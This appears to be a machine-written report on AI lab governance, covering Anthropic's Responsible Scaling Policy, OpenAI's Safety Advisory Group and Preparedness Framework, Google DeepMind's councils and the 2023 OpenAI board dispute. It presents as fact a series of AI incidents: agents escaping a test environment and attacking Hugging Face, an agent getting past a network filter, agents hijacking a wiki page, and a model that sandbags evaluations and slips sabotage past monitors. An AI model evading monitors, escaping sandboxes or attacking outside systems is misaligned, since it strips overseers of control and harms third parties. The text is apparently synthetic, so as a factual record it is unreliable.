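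This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, since doubling an input seldom doubles the result. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. But METR measured a speed-up of only 1.9 times in benchmark scores.

Version 3.4 of the policy made clear that merely offsetting a slowdown with AI does not cross the threshold. Suppose progress without AI has dropped from a ninefold gain a year to a threefold gain, perhaps because new data centres take longer to build, and AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but no faster than it was before the slowdown. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic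 recursive self-improvement. Where AI only makes up for a slowdown, there can be a strong argument that progress will continue at its present rate and not accelerate.

That suits a threshold about speed, but makes it a poor measure of how much a company relies on its AI. In this example, AI supplies half of the progress and the staff might already have stopped checking most of its work, yet the company has not reached any threshold in the policy.

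The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. So the people who apply the threshold also suggest where to set it. Version 3.4 took effect one week before July 15, the cutoff date for the August Risk Report's coverage of Anthropic's models. The timing doesn't prove anything about motives, and the change has a reasonable justification. But a company should expect questions when it changes a threshold that its models are this close to.

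### How close the call was

The August Risk Report described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In the policy's own example, that would be about 76 times effective scaling in a year, compared with 81 at the threshold.

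METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. By November, after METR's longer study of Anthropic's acceleration, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought the company looked to have crossed it, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Well-informed people can defend either answer when the estimates are this close, and the policy leaves the choice to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

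Anthropic changed its answer within weeks. On October 26 it warned in its share prospectus that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred. In a November 10 filing, it declared the threshold met, based on future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. These statements can both be true because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's future progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors reading the prospectus were the first outsiders to learn of it.

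Crossing the threshold has limited consequences. Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security research, examine its models' alignment systematically, become better than outside hackers at breaking its own safeguards, and keep central logs of all critical AI development. AI would search those logs for suspicious behaviour by staff and other AI systems, which adds to the safety tasks that models perform. If a Risk Report covers a model over the threshold and Anthropic has redacted important parts of it, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish comments. Anthropic asks for those comments within 30 days, by which time the executives have already made their decision, and nobody else gains a veto. It is also unclear whether these rules apply yet, because outside review is required when a particular model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has said only that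 it expects future models to do so.

### The promise to pause, and its removal

The threshold would matter more if Anthropic still had to stop when its safeguards fell short. In its first RSP, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter requirements for more dangerous models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the core of this promise, but the company removed it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

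| Version | In effect from | Anthropic's commitment on pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | To pause if it cannot put adequate safeguards in place before the next safety level |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | To delay in certain circumstances that depend on competitors |
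| 3.1 to 3.4 | April 2026 | The same, with a clearer statement that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases |

Under the new commitments, Anthropic would delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model over the automated R&D threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

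Anthropic has no duty to delay in the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are within months of one another and at least one of them cannot show that its models are safe, though it writes that it would strongly consider delaying. Under the old policy, doubts about whether safeguards were adequate were a reason to stop. Uncertainty now makes a duty to stop less likely to apply, because Anthropic must first have strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often not have enough information to tell.

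Anthropic gave its reasons for the rewrite in the announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Capability thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that later models would need. Anthropic thought it was better to admit the problem than to define the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply.

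Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation has not yet arisen. That concession is important because the company gave up the promise before a pause had harmed it in this way. Whether the change was wise depends mainly on how much safer the world is with Anthropic at the frontier, and the company is badly placed to judge that about itself.

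Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that readers had easily got the impression that the company could not back out of its commitments.

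Zvi Mowshowitz was much less forgiving. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises many people had relied on when they made important decisions. He also described flexibility as the new version's basic design principle, so he paid less attention than usual to its exact wording. The old promise had influence outside the company, too. GovAI notes that frameworks like the RSP became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

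Karnofsky is right about the text, and Mowshowitz is right about how people understood it. In 2025, an RSO who thought the safeguards were inadequate could point to a sentence in the policy and tell the chief executive that the company had promised not to proceed. Now the RSO has to persuade him that a pause is a good idea, with competitors a few months behind and colleagues who want to ship the model. People give in more easily when they have only their own judgment behind them. Karnofsky's defence also applies to the remaining commitments, since the same people can revise those just as easily. Anthropic brought five versions of the policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

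### Models that nobody outside has reviewed

The approval procedure applies to Risk Reports, but models can enter internal use between reports. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, and each one covers its models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. A model that enters internal use the day after that date might not appear in a regular report for about seven months.

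Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model could pose risks of misalignment or automated research significantly greater than any it has already analysed. Anthropic makes this determination itself, and the 30 days run from then rather than from the first day of use. In its next Risk Report, the company must also explain how it decided to use such models internally and whether those decisions still look reasonable given what it has since learned. By the time of that review, a model may already have spent months writing code, running experiments and helping to train its successor.

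The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has already finished training two unreleased models, which METR calls Model 3 and Model 4, between August and October 2026. Both came after the July 15 cut-off for the August Risk Report, and the next regular report is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic has a review process before internal deployment, and the August report includes a section on it. But the RSP doesn't prescribe one beyond the RSO's general duty to approve relevant decisions, so the company could change or shorten the process without changing the policy.

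### Pauses that management chose

In summer 2026, Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it disclosed in its August post on alignment and security. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, and a badly designed one can teach it to cheat or to attack other systems. The RSP has no rule on training environments, so it did not require the pause or determine who could order one, which left the decision to management.

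In the later, larger delay, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, that more than 100 others are following, and that the company will wait longer if the improvements are inadequate in January. Smaller research projects continue. UA.News reports that Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay.

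This is good evidence that Anthropic's management will accept some delay for the sake of safety. It is weaker evidence about checks on management, because the same people set the original date, chose the delay and will decide when it ends. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the November date or will see pretraining begin. The prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, as a risk to investors. The author accepts that the schedule probably changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the news came out, though index funds were due to buy the stock that day.

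The same commentary criticises Anthropic's 14-day wait for new frontier models because the company itself decides which research counts as exempt safety work. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment. Mynavi News reports that it is meant to let human researchers examine a new model, and I think two weeks is better than nothing for that. The wait is the only one of Anthropic's recent measures that directly protects time for human judgment, but version 3.4 of the RSP doesn't include it.

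Amodei continues to reject a general halt to AI development, calling it infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would notice in time, or why he would then stop. Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to the doubt about noticing in time, since the company admits there that it has recognised past accelerations only afterwards.

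Amodei doesn't want the public to depend on his word, either. He proposes a law that would require developers to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Authorities could block training and deployment that failed safety standards. This would give someone other than the chief executive the power to say no, whereas the RSP gives the board and trust that power only in the marginal-risk case.

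### The test decision under the policy

Version 3.4 does not require separate approval for relying on an AI's judgment, as the managers in the test decision propose to do. The RSO must approve "relevant" decisions to develop a model, and the decision to start a full training run probably counts as one. Dropping the re-check would change only how the company produces the evidence for that decision, and someone would have to tell the RSO about the change before the RSO could decide whether it was relevant.

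The policy requires Anthropic's subject experts to conduct risk assessments, but this requirement is not much help because it doesn't limit how much of the work they may leave to a model. An expert who read a summary of the model's grades and signed the draft could claim to have conducted the assessment.

A rule about describing safeguards gives a better basis for a check. If the last Risk Report described the human re-check as one of the company's precautions, Anthropic has to keep it or track the change and report it, generally in a later Risk Report. Anthropic should also make a strong attempt to ensure that a lasting change doesn't significantly increase the risk, and a careful RSO could insist on that before agreeing. But the managers would still comply if they dropped the re-check in March, started training three weeks early and reported the change in the summer.

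Anthropic warns in the policy that AI systems used heavily inside a major AI company could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether they are safe. It also says that once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts should meet very high standards of evidence and thoroughly consider whether AI has tampered with that evidence. The test decision would be hard to defend under this standard. But the passage is in the column of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow on its own.

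The exception for marginal risk wouldn't involve the board either. The managers argue that three weeks matter in a race, which is a claim about speed, not about how much danger other companies' models pose. If they added that the current model's grades indicated the successor was low-risk, they would need a marginal-risk argument even less, and the AI whose judgment is in question would have helped keep the decision away from the directors.

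So the outcome depends on the RSO. If the RSO learned of the proposal, they could classify it as a relevant development decision and refuse to approve the training run until people had re-checked the grades. Their power to interpret the policy would cover this. But they would be relying on information from the managers who wanted the change, without the staff criticism that a Risk Report gets, and would be opposing a chief executive who can apparently replace the RSO.

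A rule could still close this gap. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic said in its prospectus that it doesn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it is considering updating the RSP to preserve human control. The update could require the RSO's written approval, and notice to the board before training starts, whenever managers want to end a human check on safety evidence. That would add perhaps a few days to the schedule in the test decision, and the directors would learn of the change while they could still stop it.

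## Safety advisory groups at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can refuse to sign a Risk Report, but OpenAI's policy gives nobody below the chief executive a comparable power. OpenAI relies instead on its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from several departments who advise management on the company's most dangerous models. OpenAI set up the group in December 2023, along with a team called Preparedness, in the first version of its policy on catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises. The current rules are in the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

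### How a recommendation becomes a decision

Before OpenAI releases a frontier model, staff run automated tests on it and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed one of the framework's danger thresholds. If the results leave doubt, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could happen, the measures against each route to harm, how well they work and the risk that remains. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

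The SAG can then recommend deployment, request more evidence or propose stricter conditions. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The chair makes final decisions when needed, so one person chosen by management can settle the group's position. The framework does not name the members. It also lets leadership make decisions without the SAG's participation, to make clear that the group cannot "filibuster". Under the framework, the SAG should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

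One argument for limiting the group like this is accountability. If a committee could stop a release by not reaching a view, nobody would be answerable for the delay, whereas the chief executive answers to the board. But this works only if the board hears about disagreements. Under the 2023 version, by accounts from the time, the SAG sent its recommendations to the board and management at the same time. It now sends them to leadership, while the board committee gets "visibility into processes" and can ask for reports. Directors can still see a recommendation that management rejected, but they may first have to know that it exists.

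OpenAI employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. A researcher who thinks that management ignored the group could use this summary to check.

### The self-improvement thresholds

OpenAI tracks dangerous biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. The self-improvement thresholds matter most here because a company would be tempted to rely on the safety judgment of a model that can improve AI systems.

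| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The model's effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent, or by a generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| What OpenAI must do | Meet its High standard for security controls | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

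OpenAI's example of the Critical speed is an improvement as large as the step from o1 to o3, made in four weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have built about three generations at that pace before this indicator counted as met. The other indicator, the superhuman agent, could give an earlier warning, but the framework doesn't define how OpenAI would recognise one. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, while OpenAI's is a fivefold speed-up. The two companies measure progress differently, but an acceleration like the 1.9 times that METR found at Anthropic would be far below OpenAI's Critical threshold.

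The High threshold looks much closer. According to OpenAI's September account of its research, by mid-August 2026 the median researcher there (ranked by agent usage) was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, on the order of an engineer's salary. But spending is a poor measure of effect, and some of it will have gone on work that nobody used.

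The security controls required at the High threshold for self-improvement have little to do with trust in the model. They mostly protect against intruders and thieves, through measures such as access limits, encryption and audits, and don't require anyone to re-check a model's research. The framework does require safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models that are High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI has treated its leading models that way since February 2026. It also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response when a model has High capabilities of any kind and can carry out long attacks without human direction. These protections apply because of the models' hacking abilities rather than their role in the company's research. Between High and Critical, OpenAI could hand most of its safety research to models without triggering any further rule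 on self-improvement.

If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that its change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, with evidence to support that claim. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but how far it may lower its safeguards still depends on how careful that company is. Anthropic's policy requires a board vote when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, while OpenAI's requires public acknowledgment instead. The SAG also considers other companies' models whenever it assesses a deployment.

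### What the May 2026 framework adds

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers harm on a smaller scale, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also adds two categories of risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

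The loss-of-control category has three tiers. A Tier 2 model is roughly as good as an expert at complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection by a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while it works. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for the part about self-improvement. They are still more relevant to this report than anything in the older framework, because they cover models that can hide what they are doing.

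OpenAI must now write a justification for why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The SAG's recommendations inform this text "as available and appropriate". Material updates to the document go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU. OpenAI publishes the changes within 30 days.

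None of this changes who decides, and the SAG is still an advisory group. For deployment governance, the document refers back to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI called "the foundation" of its approach in the announcement. But the SAG's advice now feeds into a document with legal significance, so a manager who wants to ignore that advice has a little more to explain.

### The joint board with Microsoft

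Before the SAG existed, OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In June 2024, The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 but later confirmed his account.

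OpenAI's directors didn't learn of the test from management. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that an employee told one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting at which executives had not mentioned it. The newspaper also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had claimed the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features, and that a director who asked for the paperwork found approval for only one.

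The Deployment Safety Board had more authority on paper than the SAG has now, since its approval was supposed to come before deployment. It failed in India because a partner company bypassed it, starting a test without asking.

### Who briefs the group

An advisory group that meets occasionally depends on the people who test the models every day. At OpenAI, those people were the Preparedness team, which changed leaders often. Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, ran it first, until OpenAI moved him to other research in mid-2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him and had stepped down by April 2025, when OpenAI published the current framework. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that at the end of that year the company was looking for a new head to direct the framework's technical strategy and execution. OpenAI hired Dylan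 Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team about five months later and gave its subjects to senior staff in existing teams, with one person responsible for biological risk and another for cyber. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, relayed the company's explanation. OpenAI then denied the report. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement.

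The two accounts agree that specialists for each subject still work at OpenAI and report to Jain, and that Scandinaro has moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. They disagree about whether this arrangement is still a team, which bears on what the SAG is told. A model that is moderately worrying in both cyber and self-improvement may be very worrying overall, and somebody has to be responsible for noticing. Jain now seems to have that responsibility, while also managing the wider safety organisation.

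TNW makes a fair argument for the new arrangement. A central risk team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who sit with the engineers see problems earlier. But those specialists may be colleagues or subordinates of the people who want to ship the model. OpenAI had moved safety back into its research division in July, when its head of safety left. The framework doesn't require a separate team to write the Capabilities Report, and if the specialists write it, the SAG gets its evidence from people who answer to the research organisation. The SAG can invite independent experts to comment, but it doesn't have to.

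### When OpenAI stopped itself

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI held back its work several times.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face |
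| August 7 | Paused internal work on its Astra model that didn't meet new security controls | Tests and expert opinion that could not rule out Critical cyber capability |
| August 18 (announced) | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold | The attack, the Astra results and rapid progress in its own research |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run | New safety and security requirements for the training environment |
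| September 1 | Declared Astra Critical in cyber and its safeguards sufficient for release | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system |
| Late September | Paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot |
| September 28 (reported) | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

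OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6, after a few days of evaluations, and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The evidence later became much stronger. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently. Astra did far better than the previous model on that test too, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

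Fortune (2026) described the pause as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns and noted that the framework had committed the company to stop at the Critical threshold. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face "specifically".

Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on how one reads "halt". The company continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls and, judging by its own figures, researchers seem to have moved much of their work to models outside the restriction. But the duty to halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI already had new requirements in place when it formally called Astra Critical, four days after restarting its large run, so the halt clause may never have applied in full. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had also expected to update the policy before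 any model reached Critical. Eleven days after it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level, it still described the update as a future step.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses "we" to explain the pauses, without saying who decided on them. OpenAI didn't mention the SAG there, in its posts of August 7 and September 1, or in its *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release. Under the framework, the SAG judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it may well have reached the conclusion of August 6. Management may equally have acted on the security team's advice and informed the SAG afterwards. TNW also observed that OpenAI had not said who made the decision.

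The later cases leave the same question open. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI's report attributes the September pause to an incident on September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government sites in the summer. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If the SAG recommended against that release, management accepted its advice at considerable commercial cost, which would be the best evidence so far that the group matters. If managers decided on their own, the episode is evidence of their judgment but reveals little about the SAG. We could tell which happened if OpenAI published the group's recommendation alongside each decision, with sensitive details removed.

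Management's willingness to stop is good news either way. OpenAI gave up weeks of training on its best models, and it estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors. But as at Anthropic, the people who decide to stop also decide when to start again. OpenAI's disclosure has been uneven. Fortune reported in September that another group of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it.

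One of the new rules gives staff much lower in the organization the power to stop an activity. If automated monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and they don't need to persuade an executive first. The SAG has no equivalent rule, so leadership is free to go ahead with a model even if the SAG is unsure about it.

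However, the 30-minute rule depends on the monitors detecting something. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past the internal monitors. Without such instructions, it violated restrictions less often than the earlier model, so there is no sign that it hides things without being told to. But a committee that reads a summary of reassuring test results should know that Astra can evade monitoring when instructed.

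### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI also proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used them. The important difference from OpenAI's current reports is that a developer without an adequate argument would have to wait.

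Such an argument is harder to make for training than for deployment, because the model doesn't exist yet in its final form and its abilities may change during the run that the argument is supposed to justify. The team would have to argue that its tests at each stage would catch a problem before the next stage began. An AI would probably write much of that argument, and another AI may read it. So the value of the rule would depend on who accepts the argument. If leadership accepts it on the SAG's advice, OpenAI will have a better document, but the same people will still make the decision.

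### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divides the work among several internal councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products against Google's AI principles, and its chairs have included Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer. The AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory, focuses on extreme risks from very capable systems.

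In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, the company defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, and sets earlier alert thresholds. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff write a response plan, and a governance body, such as one of the two councils or Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council, reviews and approves it. A model that has reached a critical level can go on general release only after the appropriate body finds its safety case adequate.

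On paper, a Google council approves, while OpenAI's SAG only recommends. The difference may be smaller in practice, because senior executives sit on the councils and are likely to face the same pressures as their colleagues. The words "such as" in Google's framework also leave open which body will handle a given model, and the framework doesn't say what happens if two councils disagree. I still prefer the Google arrangement, because a manager who goes ahead without a council's approval breaks a rule, whereas OpenAI's framework allows managers to go ahead against the SAG's advice.

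Google's September 2025 revision also extended safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its capability levels for machine-learning research. This is one of the few rules at any laboratory that could send a model that does safety research to a committee before customers can use it. But deployment triggers the review, so if Google approved a model for drafting alignment tests in March and a team stopped re-checking the model's grades in June, the published rule would not clearly require a second review.

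### The test decision before the SAG

The test decision is now fairly close to OpenAI's real practice. Astra is the company's first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Suppose OpenAI's managers now propose to drop the three-week human re-check of a successor's alignment tests.

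The Preparedness Framework covers new or updated deployments, so it does not cover a decision to end a re-check. If OpenAI expected the successor to stay below Critical, the SAG might first see the matter in a report before release, months after the training run. But a successor to Astra would probably be Critical in cyber, and OpenAI would then need adequate safeguards during development as well. One safeguard it may rely on is value alignment, the claim that the model avoids harmful actions in new situations, and the alignment tests would be part of the evidence for that claim. OpenAI also says it now requires a blocking alignment evaluation before internal use. That evaluation can stop a model from being used, but in this case the current model would have written and graded it.

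The Safeguards Report should include "any notable limitations with the information provided". A staff member who took this seriously would write that no human had independently checked the grades. That disclosure is probably the SAG's best chance of learning about the change, but the person who decides whether to include it reports to the research organisation.

Once the SAG knows, it can ask for further evaluation, invite an outside expert, or have staff deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether the grader catches it. The framework already suggests that last exercise for testing monitors. For models that may underperform on purpose, it recommends better ways of drawing out their abilities or a cautious upper estimate of those abilities. Members who had read the results on Astra would have good reason to ask for all of this.

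Leadership could then repeat the managers' case and start training on Monday, and the group couldn't stop them. Its members would have to consider that the people they were opposing would decide within the year whether to reappoint them. They could record the recommendation, which employees may ask to see, and hope that a member of the board committee asks for it too.

OpenAI could make this much harder to ignore without giving the SAG a veto. It could treat ending any human check on alignment evidence as a change that requires a new Safeguards Report, and send the SAG's recommendation to the board committee on the day leadership receives it. Leadership could then wait a week before proceeding against the recommendation. In the test decision, the wait would use up one of the three weeks the managers hoped to save, but it would give the directors seven days to reverse the decision before it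 took effect.

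## A board's power to dismiss the chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

If a chief executive defies the board's decision on safety, the board's last resort is to dismiss him. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. Several people involved have since described those days under oath, so outsiders can follow the case in unusual detail.

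### Four votes out of six

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a business that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. The nonprofit's board kept control. The nonprofit's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across nearly all subjects) benefits humanity, was supposed to come before investors' returns. The Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 describes the arrangement in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which retells the journalist Karen Hao's book about the company.

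The directors did not need Microsoft's consent to change the chief executive and had no duty to protect its investment. OpenAI (2023) pointed out in announcing the dismissal that the outside directors held no shares in the company. Under the bylaws, a majority of the directors could remove another director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

The board had six members that November. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman, ran the business. Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Four votes made a majority, so Sutskever and all three outsiders had to agree to outvote Altman and Brockman.

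Until 2023, Sutskever would have needed five votes to remove Altman. Three directors left that year, which cut the board from nine members to six and the majority from five to four. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, later sued the company, and his lawyer questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not planned it, because it wasn't feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". The directors had held the legal power to remove Altman for years, but they could use it only after a few unrelated resignations.

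### Five days

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had fired him and would announce it shortly. By Hao's account, Altman asked how he could help.

The directors said in their announcement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no other reason and no example. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and said they had "the utmost confidence" in her. They removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on and report to the chief executive. He quit that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*.

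Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered that it would be consistent, and that she put it even more bluntly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think these were extreme enough.

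The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were a lot more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles on Anthropic's side. The outside directors held no shares, but OpenAI's lawyer used the deposition to suggest that one of them, Toner, was too close to Anthropic. The lawyer asked about her past association with Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder with links to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei.

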